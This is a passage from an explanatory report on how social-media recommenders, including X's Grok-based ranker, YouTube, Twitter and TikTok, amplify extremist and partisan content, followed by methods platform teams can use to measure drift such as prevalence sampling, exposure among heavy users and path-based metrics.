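X is the most prominent platform to have announced a move to language-model ranking. In October 2025 Musk said that Grok, the language model made by his company xAI, would take over ranking and process more than 100 million posts a day. The code that X released on 20 January 2026 shows a narrower change than Musk described.

X (2026) says in its notes to that release that the ranker's core architecture comes from Grok-1, an earlier open model, with custom input embeddings. Copying an architecture, which is the arrangement of a network's parts, does not copy what the original model learned from text. X adds in its May notes that the ranker learns relevance from what users liked, replied to and shared. The public ranker therefore looks like an engagement predictor built on a language model's design, and its biases should come mostly from the behaviour log.

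X's published code may not show how the live system behaves. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that the release is less transparent than it seems. Earlier versions contained explicit rules that outsiders could read, but a trained model now controls the selection.

Pretraining bias can also reach the feed through labels. Mick, who read the code released in early December 2026, reports that Grok labels posts that appear to push people to reply, share or click. X now looks up those labels for the top 200 candidates while it builds a feed. According to X's description, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no points for predicted replies. The public code omits the final switch, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is active. Mick also reports that posts labelled as insults no longer reach the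 "For You" feeds of people who don't follow the author.

These rules could reduce the reach of hostile posts that depend on angry replies, but also of a community whose ordinary speech Grok mislabels as insults. To find out how often Grok makes this error, X or an outside auditor would need to compare its labels with those of native speakers in each language.

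## How much live platforms amplify extremist content

Skewed logs, engagement targets and weak classifiers can raise the reach of extremist content, while demotion, popularity bias and most users' lack of interest lower it. Only studies of live platforms can show the net effect. Most studies of extremist content used data from 2019 to 2023, and later work has mostly measured partisan content.

### YouTube before and after its 2019 changes

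Researchers concentrated on YouTube at first, partly because they could download its recommendations in bulk. The early results conflicted. One team analysed two million recommendations and found that people could get from milder political channels to the alt-right, a white-nationalist movement, by following recommended channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) found that recommendations mostly led towards mainstream channels. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021) points out that neither study gave YouTube a viewing history to learn from, so neither tested personalised recommendations. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found the same omission in most of the research it covered.

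Whittaker and colleagues tested YouTube with accounts that built up a history. They ran three for two weeks in January and February 2019, all subscribed to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. For the first week, the accounts only loaded the home page. Then one watched seven far-right videos for every three apolitical ones, the second did the reverse, and the third stayed inactive. The researchers labelled a video extreme if it justified or glorified violence, or portrayed people as less than human.

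The first account was twice as likely to see extreme videos once it was watching mostly far-right ones. Extreme videos also appeared higher on its home page, at a median position of 5, compared with 10 for moderate videos. The other two accounts were about three times less likely to see extreme videos. Across all three accounts, 85 of the 1,443 recommended videos (6%) were extreme.

The same test on Reddit showed no significant change. But only 30 of the 2,100 posts were extreme, or about five per account per week, so the test could easily have missed a doubling in extreme posts. On Gab, a lightly moderated network popular with the far right, Whittaker and colleagues compared the "Popular" and "Controversial" timelines with the most recent posts. Neither timeline favoured extreme posts, although "Popular" ranked fringe posts above moderate ones. Technical faults on the site limited that test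 to five sessions.

Each condition used only one account, so chance could explain part of the YouTube result. The accounts had also subscribed to ten far-right channels in advance, so the test shows how YouTube responded to someone who had already chosen such material, but not whether it would have introduced a newcomer to it.

The result is also old. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend borderline content less often. It later claimed that watch time from such recommendations had fallen by 50%, and by 70% for channels people did not subscribe to.

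In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied what people saw after the change. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the US adult population. They counted a video as extremist if it came from one of 290 channels that academics, journalists or monitoring groups had labelled with terms such as white supremacist, alt-right or hateful. A second list covered 322 "alternative" channels, including Joe Rogan's, that present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

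Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and these videos made up 0.5% of all views. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. The viewers tended to have expressed resentment towards women and Black people in a 2018 survey. The researchers' model predicts about five seconds of extremist videos a week for someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism and 51 minutes for someone with the highest.

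Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", cases where a recommendation takes someone to more extreme content than they had chosen themselves. They applied four conditions, one after another.

| Condition added at each step | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
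| The participant did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most of these cases ended at an alternative channel. Only 1.0% of participants, about 12 people, reached an extremist channel this way, so the estimate is rough. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* puts YouTube's regular American audience at about 247 million, so even 1% would be roughly 2.5 million people in less than six months.

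YouTube recommended far more extremist content to people who were already watching it. When someone watched a video from an extremist channel, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel, about 3% of the study's participants, received 45% of all recommendations of extremist videos. The other 55% went to people with no such subscription, who also made about half of the clicks on these recommendations. Links from other websites brought in only somewhat more of the views of extremist videos (47%) than of videos from ordinary channels (41%).

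The main weakness of this study is that it started too late to show how people first became interested in extremist channels. Someone might have discovered these channels through recommendations in 2017, subscribed, and appeared in the 2020 data as a person who sought them out. The extension also missed viewing on phones, and Chen and colleagues treat their count of rabbit holes as a minimum.

Records of real viewing also don't show what the same person would have watched by relying on the recommender alone. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) estimated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, with bots that copied real people. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022, including 93 in which the news viewing was mostly far-right, and ran the experiment in early 2023.

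For each history, four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations instead. One took the top video in the sidebar each time, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page.

On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, the opposite of what we would expect if YouTube had been pushing people towards extremes. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and the home page moderated viewing more than the sidebar did. Results were similar for people who mostly watched far-left content.

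"Moderated" here means compared with the person's own choices. Suppose 30 of the next 60 videos a man chooses are far-right, while a bot that starts from his history and follows the recommendations gets 15 out of 60. Following the recommendations would halve his far-right viewing, but a quarter of the videos would still be far-right. His choices may also reflect what YouTube recommended to him years earlier.

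The study also measured partisanship, which is broader than extremism. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video its channel's political score and called the video far-right if that score was more than two standard deviations to the right of zero. Some of those channels will be strident but not extremist, and a calm video gets the same score as a violent one from the same channel.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing habits. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. The home page changed more slowly for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos than for those that had watched 30. Someone who loses interest in extremist content may therefore keep seeing some of it for a while, particularly if they watched it for a long time.

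### Parties and partisans on Twitter

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a team that included Twitter staff, used this holdout of nearly two million daily active accounts as a baseline. They measured the reach of tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, using this ratio:

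amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached / share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 3% of people with the ranked feed and 2% of people with the chronological feed, amplification is 50%.

Far-left and far-right parties, such as Vox in Spain and the AfD in Germany, generally had lower amplification than moderate parties in the same country. All the major parties in the comparison had positive amplification, above 200% in some cases, so a lower figure can mean a smaller boost rather than a cut in reach. The clearest difference was between mainstream parties. In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left, with the largest gap in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals).

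Legislators are a poor stand-in for extremists, because a far-right member of parliament has reasons to stay within Twitter's rules that someone praising a massacre from an anonymous account does not. The ratio also counts people reached, so someone who saw 50 AfD tweets in a day counts the same as someone who saw one. If ranking had shown a party's tweets to fewer people but filled the feeds of its keenest supporters with them, the ratio would have fallen.

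Huszár and colleagues add that people with the chronological feed still saw tweets that people with the ranked feed had shared. This probably made the two groups' feeds more alike, so the true effect of ranking may be larger than the measured effect.

Later studies help explain the averages. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023 for their study of angry tweets. Right-leaning accounts again gained more visibility from ranking. This advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. The ranker may therefore have been responding to how accounts behaved and who engaged with them, rather than directly to their politics.

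Ranking can also affect a party's reach among sympathisers differently from its total reach. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, 51 far-left participants saw tweets from the far-left accounts they followed amplified by about 22% (95% confidence interval 5% to 43%). For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran left- and right-leaning test accounts on X during the 2024 US election. The most amplified voices on each test account's own side gained more than 50% in exposure compared with the feeds of politically balanced accounts.

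### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether the ranked feed changes people's views. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment measured the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

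| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning ranking on moved an index of all the policy and news questions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but turning it off had no significant effect. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

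The accounts people followed help explain why turning ranking off didn't reverse the effect. X's ranked feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed, and less than half as many from news outlets. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The share of posts by conservative accounts in those chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

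These figures imply that conservative accounts supplied about 15% of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had stayed off the ranked feed, and about 24% for people who had used it. A ranked feed with 27% conservative posts would show 1.8 times as much conservative content as the first baseline, but only 1.1 times as much as the second. A platform that measures amplification by switching long-standing users to a chronological feed will therefore miss the effect of any accounts the recommender has already led them to follow. Twitter's original holdout avoided much of this problem because its members had never used the ranked feed.

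The asymmetry may have other causes. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger wish among chronological-feed users to control what they see. For most participants, the researchers also had to rely on self-reports of whether the person had stayed on the assigned feed.

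The experiment measured conservative and activist content, which is mostly ordinary politics, so it doesn't estimate how far X amplified extremism. It also found no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties. But the same mechanism could operate with extremist accounts. If someone follows such an account after seeing it in a ranked feed, later demoting the account in recommendations won't remove it from their chronological feed.

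### Simulated teenagers on TikTok

Advocacy groups usually test what happens to someone who shows an interest in a risky subject. *Amplifying Antisemitism*, which the anti-extremism group ISD published in May 2026, describes ten TikTok accounts that posed as British 15-year-olds in September 2025. Eight searched for and watched material on subjects such as the war in Gaza, left- or right-wing politics, or male self-improvement, and the other two were controls. After 90 minutes of manual use, a bot ran each account for 15 minutes a day over two weeks. It watched videos whose descriptions resembled the account's chosen subjects and swiped past the rest. The accounts watched more than 5,500 videos in all.

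One account was used to search for terms such as "alpha male" and "red pill". After an hour it was receiving conspiracy theories about Jewish families, and in the last manual session it received four videos that supported Hitler and either denied or celebrated the Holocaust. Another account was used to search only for left-wing causes such as climate protests and refugee support. By the end of its manual sessions, its recommendations included claims about a "Zionist occupied government", a phrase common on the far right. Accounts with no interest in politics were much less likely to receive antisemitic videos.

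These findings about individual feeds are serious because neither of those two accounts had searched for anything about Jews, but they don't show how common such feeds are. Most of the antisemitic videos were among the 233 in a conspiracy theme, so there were fewer than 466 in total, or about 7% of the roughly 6,800 videos ISD sorted into themes. Only one account was devoted to male influencers, and it's unclear whether a second would have followed the same path. The bot's rule for choosing videos may also have made each account more specialised than a real teenager's wandering attention would have.

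ISD also collected 4,412 videos from the "Editor's Picks" on Rumble, a video site popular with the American right, and found more overt antisemitism there, including slurs, than on TikTok. If editors choose these videos, as the name suggests, the result reflects their judgement more than a recommender's.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) applies the test-account approach to polarising subjects more generally.

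### Why the results differ

One platform could produce all of the YouTube findings, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose it has 1,000 users, and ten of them resemble the man in the earlier example, who chooses far-right videos half of the time. Those videos make up a quarter of the recommendations for each of the ten, and 0.1% for everyone else, including anyone with a new account.

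| Comparison | Far-right share | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A keen viewer's recommendations and a new account's | 25% and 0.1% | The recommender amplifies far-right content |
| A keen viewer's recommendations and his own choices | 25% and 50% | The recommender moderates what he watches |
| Average across all users' recommendations | 0.35% | Far-right recommendations are rare |

Whittaker and colleagues made a comparison like the first, Hosseinmardi and colleagues made one like the second, and Chen and colleagues calculated averages like the third. If everyone in this example gets the same number of recommendations, the ten keen viewers receive 72% of the far-right ones.

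Besides the choice of baseline, YouTube's 2019 changes probably account for some of the gap between the studies before and after them, but outsiders can't test this properly because they can't rerun the old recommender. Results also differ by platform. Whittaker and colleagues found amplification on YouTube but not on Reddit, although the Reddit test was too small to establish a real difference.

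Newer systems, such as X's 2026 ranker and YouTube's language-model retrieval, have replaced parts of the recommenders these studies measured. Recent audits have often focused on elections. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, for instance, found that test accounts received more Republican than Democratic content. None of the studies described here measures how much extremist content a current recommender shows to a representative sample of its users.

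### Exposure and radicalisation

Apart from the X experiment, these studies measured what people or bots saw and watched, whereas radicalisation is a change in the person. Researchers often conflate the two. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) defines radicalisation as "items or individual attributes going towards an extreme", which covers both a feed whose videos become more extreme and a person whose beliefs do. A journalist may watch neo-Nazi videos for months without adopting their ideas, and someone with an unremarkable feed may join a violent group through a friend.

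Experiments on attitudes have mostly been brief and have used ordinary political content. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, participants watched up to five videos in one session, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Some participants got recommendations that mostly shared the political slant of the last video, while others got an even mix. The effects on polarization were limited. An experiment this short can't show what a year of recommendations would do, and few researchers would be willing to assign people to watch extremist propaganda for that long.

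Interviews and forum posts cover longer periods. Whittaker and colleagues cite interviews with 44 radical Islamists, many of whom had started with only a basic interest in the ideology and followed platforms' recommendations to propaganda. *Why I Took the Blackpill* (2026) analyses posts in which incels, men who define themselves by their lack of sexual or romantic success, describe how they came to believe their situation was hopeless. Most of those who mentioned where they had found this idea named social media, and YouTube in particular.

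First-hand accounts from people who became radicalised make it plausible that recommendations contribute to radicalisation in some cases. But these accounts can't show how many others saw the same videos and lost interest. The people giving them may also misremember the order of events, or prefer to blame an algorithm for a choice they made themselves.

Following people over time helps to establish whether interest in extremist ideas or watching extremist videos came first, but either can lead to the other. Even the year-long study by Chandio and Nithyanand couldn't establish that recommendations had made anyone more extreme.

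Violent radicalisation is also too rare for most experiments to detect. Suppose a recommender doubles someone's yearly risk of taking part in political violence from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Among 50 million users, 500 more people would take part each year. But in an experiment the size of the one on X, the expected number of cases would be 0.1, even if every participant had the higher risk for a whole year. A null result on polarization in a sample of a few thousand is therefore almost no evidence about violence.

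Exposure can do harm even when nobody's views change. Jokes about gas chambers may frighten or humiliate a Jewish 15-year-old who sees them in their feed. A platform can use its own records to measure how often users see such content, but it would need years of data about people's lives to estimate how many users its recommendations had radicalised.

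## Measurements that show drift early

Outside researchers mostly see a recommender's final output, but a platform team can also measure every earlier stage. A change that begins in the training data or in candidate retrieval may be visible there before the share of harmful views moves. Teams largely have to guess how much warning this gives them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found none that covered a whole system. Only nine of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool had evaluated their monitoring in live use.

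### Signals that move before views do

The earliest signal is the make-up of the data that engineers will use to train the next ranker. They can calculate what share of the positive examples (likes, replies and so on) comes from harmful items, and how much of that share comes from the most active 1% of users. On the invented platform described earlier, a thousand enthusiasts supplied 91% of the engagement with extremist clips. If the harmful share doubles in a month and most of the increase comes from a group like this, the team can investigate before training on the data.

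The make-up of the data gives early warning only about the next model. If a feedback loop is already running, users have been through at least one round of it. The make-up of the data also gives no warning of changes engineers make themselves, such as giving replies more weight.

Next, the team checks the retrieved candidates. For a random sample of requests, it stores every candidate and calculates the harmful share separately for posts from followed accounts and posts from the similarity search. If the share from the similarity search rises from 0.1% to 0.3% while the harmful share of views stays the same, the ranker is still placing these posts too low for anyone to see, but it has three times as many chances to rank one too high. Ten thousand requests can yield millions of candidates, too many to label by hand, so the team has to rely on a classifier and accept its errors.

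At the ranking stage, the team can compare the scores of harmful items with those of harmless ones that are otherwise alike. It might pair a video that calls immigrants vermin with a news discussion of immigration in the same language, of similar length and age, from an account of similar size, and score both for the same few thousand users. Raw scores from two versions of a ranker may be on different scales, so it is safer to measure how often the harmful item outranks its partner. If that happens in 30% of comparisons under the current ranker and 45% under its replacement, the new ranker places harmful items higher relative to similar harmless ones, although it still ranks them lower in most comparisons.

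Because the pairs and users stay fixed, a surge of hateful uploads can't cause this change. But the pairs cover only the kinds of harm the team knew about when it chose them. Before launching a model, a team can run stored requests through it to measure both the candidates and the score gaps.

### Estimating prevalence from sampled views

Prevalence is the share of all content views that fall on a given kind of harmful content:

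prevalence = Σ C_i · Y_i / Σ C_i

Here C_i is the number of views that item i received in the period, and Y_i is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if not.

Counts of removed posts are a poor measure of drift. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before anyone flagged it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The company acknowledged that this rate does not show what it missed. The rate excludes hateful posts that neither the software nor any user detects.

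Since nobody can label every item, platforms label a random sample of views. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate. Reviewers decide whether each sampled video breaks YouTube's rules, and the company uses their decisions to estimate the share of all views that go to such videos. The rate excludes spam and live broadcasts. Meta's *Prevalence*, a page on the company's methods, describes a similar procedure for Facebook and Instagram. That procedure covers the parts of the apps that supply more than 90% of views, but not private messages.

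The number of labels needed in a simple random sample is

n = z² · p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected prevalence, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, a team needs 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002², or about 96,000 labels. Only about 96 of those views would be harmful.

The team can reach the same precision with fewer labels if it divides views into groups by classifier score, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and weights each group by its true share of views. If the earlier classifier's error rates for items also hold for views, it will catch 90% of views of harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of views of harmless ones.

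| Stratum | Share of views | Harmful share | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.1% | 8.3% | 3,700 |
| Not flagged | 98.9% | 0.01% | 12,400 |

The total is about 16,000 labels, a sixth of the original number. If the classifier's recall fell to 60%, the estimate would still be right on average, because reviewers also label views the classifier did not flag. But the margin of error would widen from 0.02 to about 0.036 points. Both margins are only approximate, because at 90% recall the team should expect to find just one harmful view among the 12,400 unflagged views it labels, and each one it finds raises the estimate by 0.008 points.

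YouTube uses five strata: four ranges of classifier score, and one for videos that have no score yet. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, explains that YouTube samples thousands of views a day and adjusts the sample sizes based on the previous 90 days' results. Barnett suggested that YouTube consider 30 days instead, because a 90-day average may reveal little about a rapid change.

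In Barnett's worked example, with 4,000 labels a day and a true rate of 0.2%, the daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample. One day's estimate would therefore be too noisy to reveal a rise from 0.2% to 0.25%. The noise mostly averages out over a quarter, and YouTube put its rate for early 2021 at 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. But a company that retrains its ranker every day might go through 90 versions in a quarter.

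For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence, and gives the example of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda. If reviewers found none in 7,500 randomly sampled views, they could be about 95% confident that prevalence was below that limit. But prevalence could quadruple from 0.005% to 0.02% and still be below it.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, gets faster results by having a language model label the sample every day. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), the company favours items with many views and high risk scores when sampling, then corrects for this with inverse-propensity weighting. For three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000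 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a weekly change of about 5% to 6.5% of the usual level, such as a rise from 0.1% to 0.106%.

At such low levels, even a good labeller can distort the estimate. If it catches 90% of harmful views and mislabels one harmless view in 1,000, a true prevalence of 0.1% will look like 0.19%. A team that knows both error rates can correct for them:

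true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of harmful views that the labeller catches, and f is the share of harmless views it mislabels as harmful. A small error in f matters a great deal, so the team has to keep checking the labeller against experts. YouTube's published intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes.

A change in labelling can also look like drift. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributed to better reviewer training and workflows. YouTube reported that its rate rose slightly in 2025 because it had tightened its rules on online gambling. Meta also plans to measure prevalence with AI tools in its next reports, which could cause another jump. A team can separate these effects from real change by relabelling an old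 sample under the new procedure.

Neither company's figures include borderline content. A team that wants to track it has to define it separately and label the sampled views by that definition too.

### What an average hides

Suppose that everyone on a platform watches the same number of videos, and that their exposure changes between January and June.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share for the most exposed 1% of users | 2% | 6% |
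| Harmful share for everyone else | 0.081% | 0.040% |
| Prevalence across the platform | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Proportion of all harmful views that go to the 1% | 20% | 60% |

Even a perfect estimate of prevalence would stay at 0.10%. To detect the change, the team has to calculate each user's own harmful share (harmful views divided by all views) and look at the top of the distribution. The average share among the most exposed 1% triples. If everyone in that group has the same share, the proportion of users above 5% goes from zero to 1%. Percentiles are less reliable, because if the group made up 0.9% of users, the 99th percentile would lie just outside it and would decrease.

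User reach, which Dobi and colleagues define as the share of daily users who saw at least one violating item, can also mislead. In the example it would probably fall, since 99% of people see half as much harmful content as before. Reach counts viewers, not views, and Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* makes the same distinction. Someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer.

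Chance alone also produces a group of heavily exposed users. If everyone watches 200 videos and each video has the same 0.1% chance of being harmful, about 1.7% of users will see two or more harmful videos. For the most exposed 1% of users, at least 1% of the videos they watch will be harmful, ten times the average, even though the recommender treats everyone alike. The team can avoid mistaking chance for a real pattern by identifying the most exposed users in one month and measuring what they see in the next.

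An ordinary prevalence sample contains too few views per person to calculate anyone's harmful share. The team can instead sample users and label many views for each, or use classifier scores for all of those users' views. The classifier in the earlier example would flag about 2.8% of the exposed group's views in January and 6.3% in June, while the figure for everyone else would stay near 1%. So a classifier with too many false alarms to measure the average can still detect a large change among heavily exposed users. Reviewers should check a sample of the flagged views, because a history teacher who watches documentaries about Nazism might otherwise appear among the most exposed.

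Applying the prevalence formula separately by user age, language and account age can give clues to the cause of a rise. If the rise is limited to accounts less than a week old, the cause may be the ranker's fallback predictions for new users. A rise in one language could mean that the safety classifier is missing new slang.

Small groups of users need their own samples, however. If new accounts supply 2% of views, a random sample of 96,000 views contains about 1,900 from new accounts, and at a prevalence of 0.1% about two of those would be harmful. The margin of error would be about 0.14 percentage points, larger than the prevalence. A rise in harmful content in some languages also might not appear in Meta's figures, because Meta labels samples in several languages but enforces its rules in many more.

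Measuring drift separately for each topic can reveal opposite changes that might cancel out in a single figure for all "polarising" videos. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, which used 68 test accounts, TikTok's feed steered accounts away from climate change and vaccines but reinforced an interest in US politics.

### Paths into and out of harmful content

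Two people may each watch ten harmful videos in a month, one at scattered times and the other all in a row. Harmful videos could make up the same share of each person's viewing, so a team that wants to tell the two patterns apart has to examine the order of views.

One simple path measure is the chance of moving from mild to extreme items:

P(extreme | mild) = moves from a mild item to an extreme one / all moves from a mild item

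If people watch 10,000 recommended videos straight after a mildly hostile one, and 30 of those are extreme, the chance that a mildly hostile video leads to an extreme one is 0.3% per recommended view. The team should compare this with the chance after an unrelated video, such as a cooking clip, because a surge of extremist uploads could raise both.

Another is how long it takes to leave a harmful cluster. Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, imagine a viewer who keeps choosing from the recommendations beside each video, with a greater chance of choosing those near the top. For every harmful video, they calculate the expected number of steps before this viewer reaches a harmless one:

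z = (I − M)⁻¹ · 1

M contains the probabilities of moving from one harmful video to another, I is the identity matrix, and 1 is a column of ones. Suppose there are two harmful videos, A and B. A leads to B with a probability of 0.9, B leads to A with a probability of 0.5, and otherwise each leads to something harmless. If z_A and z_B are the average numbers of steps a viewer takes to reach a harmless video from A and B, then z_A = 1 + 0.9 z_B and z_B = 1 + 0.5 z_A, which gives about 3.5 steps from A and 2.7 from B.

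If every harmful video leads to another with the same probability q, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 − q). In the 2020 study of American YouTube users, 41% of the recommendations beside extremist videos were for other extremist videos. If that share were the same for every extremist video, a viewer who chose recommendations at random would leave extremist content after about 1.7 steps on average. The number of steps rises steeply at higher values of q, from 10 at 0.9 to 20 at 0.95.

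Fabbri and colleagues score the whole system by its worst video because they want to find links worth replacing. For monitoring, that score could draw attention to a video that nobody watches, so it would help to add an average weighted by views. The calculation also assumes that the viewer never searches, gets bored or closes the app, and that the recommendations depend only on the current video. If a feed has no list of suggestions beside each video, the team would have to estimate the probabilities from the order in which people watched.

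Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Drift*, propose two scores for testing a recommender in simulation before its launch. They simulate each user's choices many times and build a map of how that user moves between items. With items divided into harmful (h) and neutral (n), the Algorithmic Drift Score is

ADS = P(h|h) · P(h|n) − P(n|n) · P(n|h)

where P(h|n), for example, is the probability that a random walk starting on a neutral item ends on a harmful one. The score runs from −1, when every walk ends on neutral items, to 1, when every walk ends on harmful ones.

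Suppose a user's walks end on harmful items 60% of the time when they start on one, and 10% of the time when they start on a neutral one. The score is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or −0.30. With two categories, the formula simplifies to P(h|h) + P(h|n) − 1, so a user whose walks end on harmful items 35% of the time from either starting point would also score −0.30. The first user enters harmful content less often but is more likely to stay there, so a team should report the two probabilities as well as the score.

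Their other score, Delta Target Consumption, is the harmful share of a user's whole history after the simulation minus the share before it. If 5 of someone's first 100 items were harmful and 15 of the next 100 are, the share rises from 5% to 10%, so the score is 5 points. The harmful share of new viewing rose by 10 points, but the score is half that because it also counts the old history.

Coppolillo and colleagues tested the scores on 2,000 artificial users and compared the results with those from a simulation that had no recommender. Drift was strongest when most users had mixed histories, because these users connected those who consumed mainly harmful items with those who consumed mainly neutral ones. Drift also grew when users followed recommendations more readily. Half of the catalogue was harmful, far more than on any mainstream platform, and the recommender was given updated histories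 but not retrained. The method may help a team compare two models before launch, but the team can't tell from these results how much drift to expect from either.

### Recommended, searched for or followed

A rise in harmful views may come from people looking for such content. To check, the team records how each view began and calculates the recommender-attributed share:

attributed share = harmful views that the recommender initiated / all harmful views

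Suppose 600 of 1,000 views of harmful content in a month began with the home page or autoplay, and 400 with searches, followed accounts or outside links. The share attributed to recommendations is 60%. If recommendations start 75% of all views on the platform, harmful content depends on them less than other content does.

The share can change even if the recommender doesn't. If the 400 other views fell to 200 the next month while the 600 stayed the same, the share would rise to 75%. So the team should also track the percentage of recommended views that go to harmful content. In a ranked feed like X's, posts from followed accounts need their own category, because the ranker selects which posts to show from the accounts the user chose to follow.

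A recommendation can also lead to later views that don't start in the feed, which makes the recommender's influence harder to measure. Suppose a man watches a recommended video, follows the channel, and then watches 50 more of its videos from his list of followed accounts. If the team classifies views by how each one began, it will attribute only one of the 51 to the recommender. Tracing the follow back to the recommendation would attribute all 51, which is too many if he would have found the channel anyway. In the experiment on X, people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, which suggests that the lower count can miss a lot of the recommender's influence.

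Searches raise the same problem, and some are prompted by something on another platform that the company has no record of. Stray and colleagues note that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from what people create, watch and share across several platforms. The two counts therefore give a rough range for how much the recommender contributes to the harm, and an experiment is needed to narrow that range.

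### Reports and outside complaints

User reports come after the harm, and their number depends on who saw the content. Suppose, as before, that fans never report extremist clips and other people report 0.2% of those they see. In one month, the clips get 100,000 views, half of them from fans, leading to 100 reports. The next month, views rise by half to 150,000, but 120,000 of them are from fans, so reports fall by 40% to 60. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports.

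Complaints from outside can take much longer to arrive, as BuzzFeed's did after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. But users, journalists and campaign groups sometimes notice a new kind of harm before a platform has defined it or trained a classifier to find it. A team that reads a sample of complaints, instead of only counting them, is more likely to learn what its other measurements miss.

The speeds below are rough estimates for a platform that logs every stage.

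| Signal | Stage | Speed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of training examples | Behaviour log | Before the next model trains | New weights or model designs |
| Simulated drift scores | Whole recommender | Before launch | How real users behave |
| Harmful share of candidates | Retrieval | Before launch, then hourly | Whether the ranker shows them |
| How often harmful items outrank matched harmless ones | Ranking | Before launch, then hourly | Harms missing from the pairs |
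| Steps to leave a harmful cluster | Recommendation lists | Daily | Whether anyone enters the cluster |
| Prevalence | Views | Daily to quarterly | Harm concentrated in a few users |
| Recommender-attributed share | Views | Daily to weekly | Recommendations that led to follows or searches |
| Harmful share for the most exposed 1% | Views | Weekly to monthly | Content the classifier misses |
| User reports | After views | Days to weeks | Viewers who like the content |
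| Outside complaints | After views | Weeks to months | Feeds that outsiders never see |

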